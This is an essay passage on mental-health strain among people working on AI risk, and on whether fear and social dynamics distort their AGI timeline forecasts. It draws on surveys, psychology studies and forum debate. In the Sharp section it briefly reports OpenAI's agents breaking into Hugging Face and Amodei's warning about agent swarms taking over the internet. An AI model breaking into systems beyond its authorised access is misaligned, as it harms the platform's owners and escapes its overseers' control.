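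Several staff at Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests the most advanced models, have reportedly taken leave or had professional counselling because of psychological difficulties. The report comes from a *Financial Times* article of 22 September, which the Korean journalist Lee (2026) summarises in *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가*. Four people with knowledge of the matter pointed to the intense testing before each new model's release and to how fast AI was improving and spreading.

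"Several" is hard to interpret without knowing how many people work there and how many take mental health leave in a normal year, since some staff do in any large organisation. A rise in leave after the pace of testing increased, larger than at other government bodies over the same period, would be much better evidence.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI, the Associated Press reported (Huamani, 2026). He warned that some people developing AI believe it could threaten human life by the end of the decade. A few days later he told the BBC that staff who remained were frightened too (The News International, 2026). He also appealed to researchers at AI companies "to consider what the next few years will actually feel like" (Fortune, 2026).

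Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Coxon left Anthropic two months before his shares in the company would have become his. That makes it harder to accuse him of exaggerating AI's power to raise the value of his shares, as critics sometimes accuse AI companies' staff of doing. He was probably sincere, and he worked with the people he described. But he didn't count how many of them were afraid, and colleagues who shared his fears were more likely to confide in him than those who didn't. People can also be frightened of what AI may do without being unwell.

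### How the work could cause distress

Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Greenberg, also spoke to a couple of therapists who mostly treat people working on existential risks. The therapists described clients who live in a constant low-level state of emergency, compulsively check the news and social media, and feel they can't slow down because time is running out.

Greenberg thinks that constantly checking AI news keeps the anxiety going. Repeated exposure to something harmless usually reduces fear, but a friend of his who flies regularly is still very afraid of flying. The friend studies the weather reports before every trip and cancels if the forecast is doubtful, so he learns only that flying is safe if he checks the weather obsessively and it turns out perfect. Someone who reads every post about a new model may similarly come to feel that keeping watch is what prevents disaster. Greenberg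 guesses that at least 97% of the time, such a reader learns nothing new about the danger from an alarming article.

Unlike flying, advanced AI may really be dangerous, but reading a tenth article about the same model rarely lets anyone do more about it.

People working on AI risk may feel guilty about resting because of how many lives they think their work could save. Suppose Clara believes that an hour of her work lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a hundred billion. With eight billion people alive, that hour saves 0.08 lives on average, so taking a four-hour evening off means saving 0.32 fewer lives, or about one fewer for every three evenings. Ordinary jobs don't give people this reason to feel guilty about an evening off. The calculation is unreliable, because Clara can't measure her effect on extinction and her sixtieth hour of work in a week will achieve much less than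 her tenth, but it may still make her feel guilty. One of Greenberg's respondents wrote that because the need is effectively unlimited, "no amount of work registers as enough".

Short timelines could make this guilt worse. If Ben knew that AGI would arrive by 2029, he might reasonably work eighty hours a week until then and rest afterwards. If he knew it would arrive in 2045, he would pace himself. But he gives the early date a 30% chance, so he may feel that resting is reckless and also feel foolish for working without rest. The therapists told Rodriguez that clients often alternate between working intensely and collapsing, and one respondent described swinging between frantic work and deep burnout.

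The work also has no clear end, because each new model brings another round of testing, and its successes are hard to confirm. An engineer can see that a bridge is standing, but if a safety researcher helps prevent a catastrophe, nobody can be sure that it would have happened otherwise.

Finally, the therapists attributed their clients' distress to isolation. Friends and relatives may think the clients are alarmist or have joined a cult. Another psychotherapist, who has clients in AI safety, describes a typical case in which a woman's therapist treats her fear of AI as irrational, leaving her more anxious and more alone. The September polls suggest that many Americans now share the worry, though reporting it to a pollster takes far less commitment than building a career around it.

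Timelines matter more directly in disagreements within the field. Rodriguez's therapists had clients who could no longer relate to some of their closest friends because their beliefs differed. Two researchers may disagree about whether superintelligence is two or twenty years away, or whether it is right to work on safety at a company like OpenAI. Staying friends is hard if one thinks the other is helping to cause a disaster.

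Therapists see only people who seek therapy, so they can't tell how common any of this is. The psychotherapist who described the isolated woman reports that feelings of meaninglessness, powerlessness, alienation and inadequacy are far more common among clients who work on AI safety than among other clients. This is one clinician's impression, and people distressed about AI have a particular reason to choose a therapist who writes about it.

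### Long hours, insecure jobs and status

Much of this distress could have a more ordinary cause, which is long working hours. TechSpot summarises BBC interviews with current and former staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. Some at OpenAI and Anthropic said that big development pushes could last for weeks and take more than 90 hours a week. Someone who works 90 hours a week and sleeps eight hours a night has about three hours a day for everything else.

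A former OpenAI employee described weekend work, regular "crisis meetings" and harsh performance reviews that could end in sudden dismissal. Workers at Meta said the company had given people little choice about moving to AI teams, and that they felt on call even when they weren't working. One said the work had no clear endpoint. These complaints closely resemble those of Greenberg's respondents, but they are about deadlines and managers, and someone could have all of them without fearing extinction. Amin Shali, who left Google in May, blamed night-time work on internal systems failing after the company shifted resources to AI. He said his sleep and health had improved since he left.

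Outside the large companies, many people in AI safety have little job security. By one estimate, organisations devoted to AI safety had about 1,100 full-time staff in 2025. People who run training programmes expected to offer 2,000 to 2,500 places on research fellowships in 2026. Many fellowships last only a few months, after which people must apply for another fellowship, a grant or a job. MATS, a well-known programme, accepted about 15% of applicants around 2024 and has since accepted 4–7%. Of 18 researchers MATS tracked, three were unemployed five months after their funding extensions ended, and about as many worked at established organisations.

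Competition for status may add to the strain. Greenberg suggests that people in these communities feel they will win admiration by working the hardest, and may keep pushing themselves even when nobody admires it any more. Rodriguez said she had thought she worked hard purely to do good, but on reflection she also wanted other people, including her manager, to think well of her. Imposter syndrome, the second most common difficulty in Greenberg's survey, is easier to explain by competition than by dread, because people can doubt their own ability in any field full of talented people.

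The two explanations overlap, because believing in a short timeline can lead people to work long hours. If that belief led people to work ten more hours a week, and those hours added two points to their score on a distress scale while worry about AI added one more, the belief would have raised their distress by three points. A researcher who compared only people with equal working hours would find a difference of one point, and might wrongly conclude that timelines hardly matter. But if a manager had imposed the extra hours on everyone, the researcher would be right to leave out their effect.

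### Are young academics any less distressed?

If ordinary working conditions explain most of the distress, people in other competitive, insecure careers should be similarly distressed. Early-career academics are a natural comparison because they too depend on short contracts, compete for a few permanent posts and find it hard to tell when they have done enough.

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of depression, anxiety, and suicidal ideation among Ph.D. students* (Satinsky and colleagues, 2021) estimated that 24% of doctoral students had clinically significant symptoms of depression, based on 16 studies, and that 17% had clinically significant symptoms of anxiety, based on nine. The individual studies varied a great deal. In *Nature*'s 2019 survey of more than 6,000 doctoral students, 36% had sought help for anxiety or depression caused by their studies, and about half said their university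 had a culture of long hours. In its 2020 survey of more than 7,000 postdoctoral researchers, 51% had considered leaving science because of concerns about their mental health at work.

The academic studies used questionnaires with a threshold for serious symptoms, while Greenberg's respondents ticked a word on a list. The 24% is therefore not comparable with the 29% of his respondents who reported depression or hopelessness, nor the 17% with the 54% who reported anxiety or worry. His screening for clinical disorders found very few cases, which suggests that people in his survey were, if anything, less ill than doctoral students.

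The figures for leaving are easier to compare. In *Nature*'s survey, 51% of postdoctoral researchers had considered leaving science, while 45% of Greenberg's respondents had considered either leaving or just cutting back. People chose whether to take part in both surveys, so the six-point gap means little. Still, none of this evidence shows that people who work on AI risk are more distressed than other ambitious young people in insecure careers.

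Doctoral students and AI safety workers could report similar levels of distress for different reasons. Doctoral students often earn little, whereas some AI safety jobs pay well, so AI safety workers might worry less about money but more about catastrophe. To test this, researchers would have to give both groups the same questionnaire in the same month, with questions about pay, contract length, hours and beliefs about AI.

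### Lessons from climate change and nuclear war

Surveys about other global threats can show whether people who don't work on a threat become distressed about it. *Climate anxiety in children and young people and their beliefs about government responses to climate change* (Hickman, Marks and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. Of these, 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, and more than 45% said their feelings about it harmed their daily lives. Few of them can have had jobs in climate policy, so working long hours in such jobs can't explain the result.

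Worry and its effects on daily life tended to be greater in poorer countries and in those that climate change had already affected more directly. People who believed governments were failing to respond also tended to be more distressed. Coxon similarly complained that AI companies were racing when they should have been careful. People who work on AI risk may be distressed partly because they think those in charge are failing to prevent an avoidable danger.

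Hickman and colleagues questioned each person once and relied on participants' own accounts of what caused their feelings. A young person who was already anxious might have blamed climate change for problems that had other causes. The same doubt applies to Greenberg's survey, in which respondents judged for themselves which difficulties came from their work.

In the early 1980s, American psychiatrists reported that many children and teenagers were afraid of nuclear war, though most of the early studies included only students the researchers could easily reach. Fiske (1987) reviewed research on adults in *People's reactions to nuclear war* and found that the typical American thought a nuclear war would be horrific but seldom worried about one. People can evidently live for years under a threat they consider real without much daily distress, which fits the calm that Carlsmith described among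 people who accept the arguments about AI. We can infer less from this research about people who have to think about the threat every working day.

Unlike most of this research, *Fear of nuclear war increases the risk of common mental disorders among young adults* (Poikolainen et al., 2004) followed the same people over time. It reports that Finnish adolescents who often feared nuclear war were more likely to have a common mental disorder five years later. The fear came first, so the later disorder can't have caused it, but an anxious temperament could have caused both. The same could be true of people who worry about AI.

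Climate and nuclear research makes it plausible that fear of a global catastrophe can harm people regardless of their working conditions. But neither Hickman nor Fiske compared people who expected disaster in three years with people who expected it in thirty, so this research gives little evidence about whether expecting it sooner makes the harm worse.

### Is uncertainty worse than bad news?

A short timeline means that a catastrophe could happen sooner, but people usually still don't know whether it will happen. Some of their distress may come from this uncertainty.

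De Berker, Rutledge and colleagues (2016) tested how uncertainty affects stress in *Computations of uncertainty mediate acute stress responses in humans*. Their 45 participants played a computer game in which they guessed whether there was a snake under a rock. Whenever there was a snake, they received a painful electric shock on the hand, whatever they had guessed. The chance of a snake kept changing, so participants had to keep learning it. Their stress, measured by their own ratings, sweating and pupil size, was greatest when the chance of a shock was about 50%, and lower when they knew a shock was coming.

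A simple measure of this kind of uncertainty is

p(1 − p)

where p is the probability of the event. It is zero when the event is impossible or certain and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when p is 50%. Ann's 90% for AGI by the end of 2029 gives 0.09, and Ben's 30% gives 0.21. If people reacted to AGI as they did to the shocks, Ben would be under more stress than Ann, even though her timeline is shorter. A survey that assumed distress must rise steadily as timelines get shorter could miss such a pattern.

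The experiment was very different from worrying about AI, though. Participants found out within seconds whether a shock was coming, and the worst outcome was a painful shock to the hand. Those whose stress followed the uncertainty most closely guessed better, so the stress may have helped them to learn. Someone who worries about AGI for five years gets no such quick feedback to learn from.

Research on Huntington's disease involves stakes closer to those of AI risk. Huntington's is an incurable inherited disease that gradually damages the brain, usually from middle age, and the child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting it. In the late 1980s, doctors became able to tell people whether their own risk was much higher or lower than that. *The psychological consequences of predictive testing for Huntington's disease* (Wiggins, Whyte and colleagues, 1992) followed 135 Canadians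 for a year. Of these, 37 learned that their risk was higher and 58 that it was lower. The other 40 either chose not to have the test or got an uninformative result.

The people who got good news became less distressed. The people who got bad news were no more distressed at any later point than before the test, and their distress fell slightly over the year. After twelve months, they were less depressed and had greater wellbeing than the people whose risk hadn't changed.

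The people who took the test had chosen to and had counselling, so they may have been unusually well prepared for bad news. With only 37 people in the group, the average could also mask a few severe reactions. But the study shows that a frightening answer can be easier to live with than uncertainty. Every new model gives people with short timelines more evidence, but they still don't know whether things will go well. If uncertainty causes the distress, someone who moves from expecting AGI in 2045 to 2029 might feel worse mainly because they now think about the question every day.

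### What people gain from the work

Several of Greenberg's respondents said their anxiety fell once they began to do something about AI risk, even something small. A couple complained that the survey question about how hard the work had been on their mental health gave them no way to say that the work had improved it. Hopelessness had been one of their biggest problems, and the work had largely resolved it.

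Rodriguez remembers a high when she first took existential risk seriously. She felt she had learned something important and had a chance to help, and therapists told her this was common. Greenberg adds that the work can give people a sense of meaning, a community that shares their concerns, and the appeal of special knowledge. Others enjoy the intellectual challenge. People can have these benefits and still burn out, since they may work too much because the work matters so much to them.

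People who believe in the danger but can't do anything about it may be worse off than those who work on it. One parent, who learned about AI risk only after their second child was born, wrote in an online discussion that they felt responsible for whatever their children would suffer and couldn't stop thinking about it. A survey of people who work on AI risk would not include anyone in that position.

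This makes it hard to learn how timeline beliefs affect distress from workers alone. Suppose people with long timelines and ordinary jobs score 5 on an anxiety scale, believing in a short timeline adds 3 points, and working on AI risk subtracts 2. People who hold the belief and work on AI risk would then score 6. A researcher who compared them with the general public would find a difference of only 1 point, and would greatly underestimate the harm from the belief and miss the benefit of the work.

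### How to isolate the effect of a timeline

A good study would include people who work on AI risk, people who share their timelines but have other jobs, and people in similarly competitive careers who rarely think about AGI. Every three months, researchers would ask each person for the chance of AGI within five years, the chance of catastrophe if it comes, their working hours and how long their contract or funding will last. They would also use standard questionnaires for anxiety, depression and burnout. Then they could compare each person with their own earlier answers, using a model such as

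Dᵢₜ = aᵢ + mₜ + βSᵢₜ + γCᵢₜ + eᵢₜ

Dᵢₜ is the distress of person i in month t, S is the probability they give to AGI within five years, and C is the probability they give to catastrophe if AGI arrives. The term aᵢ covers whatever stays the same about a person, such as an anxious temperament, mₜ covers events that affect everyone that month, and eᵢₜ is whatever remains unexplained. The coefficient β is how much distress rises when a person's timeline gets shorter but their view of the danger stays the same.

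Suppose that after a new METR result, some researchers raise their probability of AGI within five years from 30% to 50%, and their average anxiety score rises from 6 to 9. Among colleagues in the same jobs who don't change their forecasts, the average rises from 6 to 8. A busy month or the news itself would explain two of the three points, and the shorter timeline might explain the third. Anyone studying this would need to run the analysis with and without adjusting for working hours to see how much of the effect came from people working harder.

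Anxiety might lead people to expect advanced AI sooner, rather than being a result of that expectation. This would be more likely if people's anxiety usually rose before their timelines shortened.

An experiment would deal with this problem better. Researchers could invite a randomly chosen half of a group to a workshop on the evidence for and against short timelines, and invite the other half six months later. A workshop meant only to frighten people would be hard to justify. Covering both sides would probably shorten some people's timelines and lengthen others', which is useful because distress should then rise in some people and fall in others. The workshop would have to be thorough, because Menon and Zhang's short text barely changed what people expected.

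Researchers could also separate the two explanations by following people who leave AI safety for work with normal hours and a permanent contract but don't change their minds about AGI. If their distress fell to their new colleagues' level, working conditions would have caused most of it. If it stayed high, or rose because they could no longer do anything about the danger, their belief about AGI would be the more likely cause. Neither Greenberg's survey nor the Australian and New Zealand one followed people after they left.

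## Can fear and urgency distort judgement about timelines?

Many people who work on AI risk report anxiety, guilt and trouble switching off. If believing in a short timeline causes some of this distress, the distress might also affect their estimates. Someone frightened by a 30% chance of AGI by the end of 2029 might come to think 40% is more plausible without having learned anything new.

### What fear does to estimates of risk

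Lerner and Keltner (2000), in *Beyond Valence*, argued that how people judge risk depends partly on the particular emotion they feel. Psychologists had previously grouped emotions by whether they felt good or bad, and expected any bad mood to make people more pessimistic. Fear and anger both feel bad, but a frightened person feels uncertain and powerless, which should make risks look bigger. An angry person feels sure of what happened and able to act, so the same risks should look smaller.

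Lerner and Keltner's *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001) reports four studies of how the two emotions affect people's judgement of risk. In the first, 75 students chose between two responses to a deadly disease. One was certain to save some of the people at risk, and the other might save everyone or no one. Students prone to fear tended to prefer the certain option, while students prone to anger tended to prefer the gamble. In the second, 601 students compared their own chances of experiencing various events, such as having a heart attack before 50 or marrying someone wealthy, with other people's chances. Fearful students were pessimistic, while angry students' answers were closer to those of happy students. The third study, with 118 students, found that the judgements of fearful and angry students differed most for events where it was unclear how much control people had. In the fourth, Lerner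 and Keltner made people afraid or angry and found the same contrast, which suggests that the emotions caused it.

The attacks of 11 September 2001 allowed researchers to repeat the test with a real threat. In *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* (2003), Lerner and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans aged 13 to 88. According to Lerner's account in Schneier on Security's *Security Perception* (2008), the team first identified news clips about the attacks that frightened people and others that made them angry. In the survey, fear raised people's estimates of risk and made them plan more precautions, while anger did the opposite. Men gave lower estimates than women, and differences in emotion explained 60–80% of that gap.

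On average, people put their own chance of being directly affected by terrorism in the next year at 20%, and the average American's at 48%, according to The Washington Post's *More Afraid Than We Should Be* (2003). For even the lower figure to be right, attacks would have had to affect about 57 million people. The two figures also contradict each other, because the average of people's own risks in a representative sample should match the average American's risk. Still, these high estimates don't by themselves show that fear was responsible, since people had just seen an attack that few had imagined. The difference between the groups who saw different clips is better evidence.

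A recent attempt to repeat the earlier work had mixed results. In *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025) gave 780 American adults a survey based on the first three studies from 2001. More fearful people were less optimistic about their own futures (a correlation of −0.39, which accounts for about 15% of the variation), but they were no more cautious when choosing between a certain option and a gamble. Angrier people were slightly more pessimistic overall, and appeared more optimistic only after Lu and colleagues adjusted for fear and happiness. For bad events such as illness and accidents, fear and anger were both associated with pessimism, even after the adjustment.

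An AI catastrophe would be a bad event, so someone who is angry with AI companies won't necessarily think it is less likely. But Lu and colleagues did not induce fear or anger in the participants, and fearful people may really have had worse prospects. The participants also compared their own chances with other people's, which is quite different from estimating when a technology will arrive.

None of these experiments asked about AI timelines, and fear's effect on timeline estimates could depend on what people expect from AGI. Fear might lead someone who dreads AGI to expect it sooner, and someone who hopes it will cure a disease in time to expect it later. Researchers could test this by frightening a randomly chosen group with a film that has nothing to do with AI, then asking all participants to estimate the chance of AGI by 2029. A film about AI would be less useful, because people might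 reasonably treat its contents as evidence.

Even if fear does raise the estimate, and the higher estimate causes more fear, the result need not be a spiral. Suppose the evidence supports a probability e, and fear adds a fraction k of whatever probability the person currently holds. The estimate then settles at

p = e + kp, which gives p = e / (1 − k)

If the evidence supports 30% and k is 0.2, the person ends up at 37.5%. If k is 0.5, they end up at 60%. For someone who copes by denying the danger, k would be negative, and a value of −0.2 would lower the estimate to 25%. Nobody has measured k for AI timelines.

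### How a community can settle on one number

People with short timelines are more likely to choose a career in AI safety, so a survey of the field will find shorter timelines than a survey of everyone who has studied the question. Imagine 100 equally well-informed people, of whom 60 put the chance of AGI by 2029 at 10%, 30 put it at 30%, and 10 put it at 50%. Their average is 20%. If the ten who said 50% join the field, along with ten of those who said 30%, the average inside the field is 40%. An outsider who took the field's average as the expert view would be misled, even though nobody had made a mistake in their own estimate.

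People may also be drawn to these ideas for reasons other than the evidence. One is the appeal of special knowledge, which Greenberg mentioned to 80,000 Hours and which would be just as strong if the knowledge were false. A reply to an online essay about AI and doom suggests that expecting the end of the world also gives people an excuse to ignore unpaid bills and other problems they could fix.

People in the field hear each other's forecasts and may move towards them. This is sensible if the others know something, but it makes agreement less informative. Suppose Ben initially thinks there is a 20% chance of AGI by 2029. He also thinks a competent forecaster has a 60% chance of predicting AGI by then if it is coming and a 40% chance if it isn't, so one such prediction multiplies his odds by 1.5 (60/40).

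| What Ben hears | His odds multiply by | His new estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One forecaster predicts AGI by 2029 | 1.5 | 27% |
| Ten predict it, all repeating the same source | 1.5 | 27% |
| Ten predict it independently | 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58 | 94% |

Most real groups fall between the last two rows. If each pair of forecasters' errors has a correlation of ρ, averaging n forecasts reduces error as much as averaging

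n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ten forecasters and a correlation of 0.5, that is only 1.8.

Arguments for short timelines often share a source, METR's time horizon. Ten people who each check METR's calculations may catch errors in the arithmetic, but if METR has mismeasured how long the tasks take humans, all ten will be wrong in the same way. Sceptics can also overcount evidence, for example by treating ten articles that cite one study of Danish workers as ten separate reasons to expect AI to have little effect.

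### A review date for alarm

Michael Smith, who writes as Valentine, co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning. He has since said that he had been using fear of the end of the world "like an addictive drug". In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, he proposed in June 2025 that people worried about AI should seriously reconsider their focus on doom if the situation still feels much the same in January 2028.

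Valentine compares talk of AI risk to a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise in pitch for ever but actually repeats. He expects people to say in 2028 that AGI will take a little longer than they had thought but is still just around the corner. He suggests this happens because some people carry distress from early childhood and express it as horror about the world. When others agree that things are terrible, these people feel heard but not comforted, so they describe the danger in even stronger terms. Since AI is also a real danger, they can always answer that their fear is about AI.

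Valentine also has a practical objection to alarm. It makes sense in a burning house, because people can get out quickly, but if the house is sinking into quicksand over decades, frightened people will be exhausted long before they find a solution. He thinks the community around the website LessWrong has been trying to scare people into action for about twenty years, with unclear results.

Valentine calls his proposal a kind of stop-loss order. Investors use these to sell a share automatically if it falls to a price they chose in advance, so that they don't have to decide while they are losing money. He acknowledges that his theory of childhood distress may be wrong and would be hard to disprove, and that he can't define precisely what "basically like it does today" means.

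Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, replied that 2028 was the wrong date. Most people he knew with fairly short timelines thought AGI was most likely to arrive in 2032–2037, and by his rough estimate 80% of recorded predictions gave no reason to expect disaster before 2028. Valentine answered that he hadn't known this, because almost everything he heard was about the next few years. Habryka agreed that very short timelines get disproportionate attention, but thought this was somewhat justified because those are the cases in which governments would need to act now. Another commenter replied that the need for government action isn't why short forecasts spread, so they are unlikely to get the right amount of extra attention.

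Others objected that a quiet 2028 would be evidence that AGI is further away, but only weak evidence of how dangerous it will be when it comes. Valentine said this missed his point, because he wanted to know what people would observe if emotional distress, rather than a sound reading of the evidence, explained their focus on doom. One commenter answered that timelines matter more to people drawn to stories of doom than they matter for planning, so a community that spends far too much time on dates is probably responding to emotion. That idea is reasonable, but to apply it, people would first have to agree on how much attention dates deserve.

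Another asked why, if the predictions turned out to be distorted, anyone should blame childhood distress in particular. One person who thought that AI could well cause a catastrophe before 2030 didn't recognise Valentine's description at all. This person tended to grow calmer until a new announcement from OpenAI made them look at the evidence again.

Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, denied choosing an early date to frighten people and said he had believed it. He now gave a 50% chance by the end of 2028, about a year later than he had estimated a year earlier, and said it was "really nice, psychologically" to have timelines that were getting longer. His forecast clearly affected how he felt, and the relief gave him a motive to push the date back.

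### Valentine's test in late 2026

The review date is still thirteen months away, but AI is already much more capable than it was in June 2025. Only a sharp reversal in 2027 would give someone who had agreed to Valentine's proposal reason to conclude that little had changed.

Valentine expected people to find the situation ever more dire without an actual catastrophe, and so far they have. But Habryka had also written that things would probably become steadily more tense as AI progress sped up, so the growing alarm does not favour either view over the other.

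It is better to compare how long forecasters think is left. If a forecast date moves back by a year every year, the wait never shrinks, which is the pattern Valentine described. Kokotajlo's forecast followed this pattern in the year before June 2025. When he replied to Valentine, his forecast date was about three and a half years away. By April 2026 his median for an "automated coder" was mid-2028, a little over two years away, and in November he expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. These are different milestones, so the comparison is rough, but the wait appears to have shrunk.

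Two other replies can now be checked against events. One commenter expected language models to stall before 2028, if they hadn't already. The growth in time horizons since then counts strongly against a stall in 2025 or 2026. Another wrote that continued revenue growth at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 and 2026 would be an early sign that investment wasn't about to slow down. Both companies' revenue has since grown faster than forecasters expected. The second comment is more useful because it named in advance a sign that anyone could look up.

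In *Some of All Fears*, the technology writer Andrew Sharp (2026) says the alarm about AI is out of proportion to what has happened. He calls AI leaders' fears "vague and unfalsifiable" and their industry an echo chamber. He points out that in 2019, researchers at OpenAI, including Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic, thought the language model GPT-2 was too dangerous to release. Sharp also thinks people overreacted when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the agents did little harm.

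The GPT-2 example is fair, since that model was weak by present standards. But the charge of vagueness doesn't fit every warning Sharp quotes. In September, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could become able to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That warning gives a period, March to September 2027, and a scale of damage. It is still hard to check, because a swarm could be capable of this without doing it.

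### The comparison with failed prophecies

People who suspect that AI forecasters will never admit they were wrong sometimes compare them to religious groups whose prophecies failed. The best-known study of such a group is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, said that extraterrestrials had told her of a great flood on 21 December 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. Festinger and his co-authors joined the group under false pretences, along with several paid observers. They reported that when no saucer came, Martin announced that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. They also reported that her followers, who had avoided publicity, now eagerly sought converts. The case helped launch the theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds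 that people feel discomfort when their beliefs conflict with each other or with the facts, and may change or defend beliefs to reduce it.

*Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) uses Festinger's newly opened papers to argue that the book's main claims are false and that its authors knew it. Martin's group had sought converts for months before the flood was due. Martin and her chief supporter, the doctor Charles Laughead, had sent out messages, and Laughead had published her prophecy in a magazine. When the flood did not come, the group broke up. Martin soon told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically, and the 24 volumes of her later teachings neither defend nor describe the prediction.

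The researchers also shaped what they claimed to observe. Members treated Riecken as a spiritual authority and called him Brother Henry. On the night the prophecy failed, he mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation and walked out. He then came back and declared that his doubts were gone. Martin wrote the message saying the flood had been called off only after he did so. Observers and authors made up about a third of the group, according to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*.

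Other groups have mostly behaved as we would expect from Kelly's account. Kelly cites studies of a Pentecostal group, a Baha'i group and the Jehovah's Witnesses in which failed predictions did not lead to more recruitment, and in several cases reduced it. Two scholars of religion, J. Gordon Melton in 1985 and Lorne Dawson in 1999, concluded in influential reviews that religious groups often survive failed predictions. Kelly replies that surviving groups are easier to find and study than those that fell apart. Of the five groups Melton used as cases, two fell apart immediately and a third lost many members.

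Kelly's criticism has limits. Martin and the Laugheads went on believing in messages from extraterrestrials, and the historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that Kelly should have paid more attention to how their commitment deepened. Gulyas thinks the theory of cognitive dissonance holds up despite the flaws in this study, which is reasonable given how much other research it has inspired. But the book can no longer support the claim that believers typically respond to a failed prediction by believing more strongly.

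Martin's prediction was never closely comparable to AI forecasts. He named one day and relied on messages that nobody else could check, while most AI forecasters give a range of dates and cite public measurements. Their errors about AI's test scores have mostly been underestimates. The similarities are social, in that people in both cases gave up jobs, gathered with others who agreed and felt that outsiders didn't understand. For that reason, it would be worth watching what people like Ann do if AGI hasn't arrived by the start of 2030. She could reasonably keep believing that it will come one day, but it would be a bad sign if she said that 2029 had never mattered much, or moved her 90% to 2032 without explaining what she had got wrong.

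### Where a belief comes from and whether it is true

A belief that comes from fear can still be true. A nervous person who checks the kitchen every night may one night find a fire. Valentine's parents told him that every generation had its own terror about the end of the world, and they were right that many such predictions failed. But nobody would have survived to report a correct prediction of human extinction, and a prediction of disaster can also fail because people acted on the warning.

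The origin of a belief does affect how much other people should learn from it. If Ann would have predicted AGI by 2029 whatever the evidence was, Ben learns nothing from her forecast, and he should return to the estimate he would have had without it, but go no lower. Her forecast would be evidence against AGI by 2029 only if she were more likely to make it when AGI was not coming by then. So if a critic proved that half of the AI safety community was acting out childhood distress, Ben would have a reason to ignore those people's forecasts, but he would still have to account for METR's measurements.

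Fear can also be proportionate. A person with good grounds for believing they have a 10% chance of dying in a catastrophe within ten years has reason to be afraid. Fear might even improve their forecast if it leads them to study the subject more closely than a relaxed colleague does.

Several pressures can also push people to dismiss short timelines. Sharp writes that "crazy people are not worth indulging if you'd like to stay sane". Peace of mind is a good reason to stop reading about AI, but it has no bearing on whether the people Sharp calls crazy are right. Someone halfway through a long professional training has a financial reason to hope that AI won't replace the profession, and an academic may fear looking foolish by predicting AGI. Most people would also like their lives to continue as planned. AI companies have mixed incentives, because forecasts of powerful AI can attract investors,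 but regulators may take an interest if the forecast is catastrophe.

Nobody has measured all these pressures, so forecasters cannot reliably correct a timeline for the combined effect. They can still look for signs of bias in how their own estimates change.

### Checks that work in both directions

Written predictions with dates are the simplest safeguard, because people remember their past judgements badly. *Evolving Judgments of Terror Risks* (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2005) followed Americans from late 2001 to late 2002 and found that their estimates of the risk of terrorism changed over the year, but that they did not recognise how much. Medical News Today (2005) reported Fischhoff's advice to consult historical records instead of memory when judging past decisions. People who predicted in 2025 that AI would stall need a written record as much as people who predicted that AGI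 would arrive in 2026.

A bet can expose vague thinking if it matches the forecast. On the blog Astral Codex Ten, a commenter challenged someone who had given a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, defined as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. The commenter wanted to bet on employment at odds of 3 to 1, which are fair for a 25% chance. But the forecaster had given only a 50% chance that AI would actually do half of all knowledge jobs within ten years of AGI. That put the chance of both at about 12.5%, for which fair odds are 7 to 1. A forecaster could refuse the 3 to 1 bet and still sincerely believe the 25% forecast.

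Forecasters can check whether mood is affecting their estimates by recording one before alarming news, one just after it and one a week later. A jump that fades even though the news is still true may have come from emotion. Groups can ask each member to name the two or three sources that matter most to their forecast, then count the distinct sources as well as the people.

The most demanding check is to say beforehand what would raise or lower an estimate. Suppose Ben thinks there is a 60% chance that METR's longest horizon will exceed 200 hours by November 2027. He plans to raise his probability of AGI by the end of 2029 from 30% to 38% if it does, and to cut it to 18% if it doesn't. This plan follows Carlsmith's averaging rule, because 0.6 × 38% + 0.4 × 18% = 30%.

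Suppose Clara also starts at 30% and gives the same 60% chance of a high result, but would go up to 45% after a high result and stay at 30% after a low one. Her average is 39%, which breaks the rule. Repeated every year, this would produce the endlessly rising alarm that Valentine described. A sceptic who starts at 5%, and would drop to 2% after a low result but stay at 5% after a high one, makes the same mistake in reverse.

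## What helps people who expect advanced AI soon?

Someone whose forecast passes all these checks may still lose sleep over it. Ben could have good reasons to put a 30% chance on AGI by the end of 2029, revise that number correctly after every METR result, and still burn out in 2027. Psychologists have good treatments for worry, but some of the best-known ones work by showing people that their fears are exaggerated, which may not be true of Ben's.

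### When weighing the evidence doesn't help

Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) is a family of treatments for changing the thoughts and habits that keep distress going. In one standard exercise, the client identifies the thought behind a worry and lists the evidence for and against it. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Greenberg gives the example of someone whose friend hasn't replied to a text, and who may think the friend no longer likes them. Looking at the evidence often makes people's thinking more realistic, and they feel better.

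Greenberg thinks the exercise is unhelpful for most people who worry about AI risk, because they have already thought a lot about the evidence and concluded that the danger is real. If they do it again, they will reach the same conclusion. A therapist who keeps suggesting it may also seem dismissive.

The exercise can still help with beliefs that go beyond the evidence. Greenberg says anyone who is certain of doom is overconfident, so a client who feels certain could benefit from listing reasons for doubt. *Climate anxiety among nursing students*, a 2026 review, suggests that CBT could help students correct catastrophic beliefs about climate change, though it found no study that had tested this in nursing students. A therapist could question Ben's belief that missing one day's AI news would be a disaster without disputing his 30%.

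### Accepting a danger and acting on it

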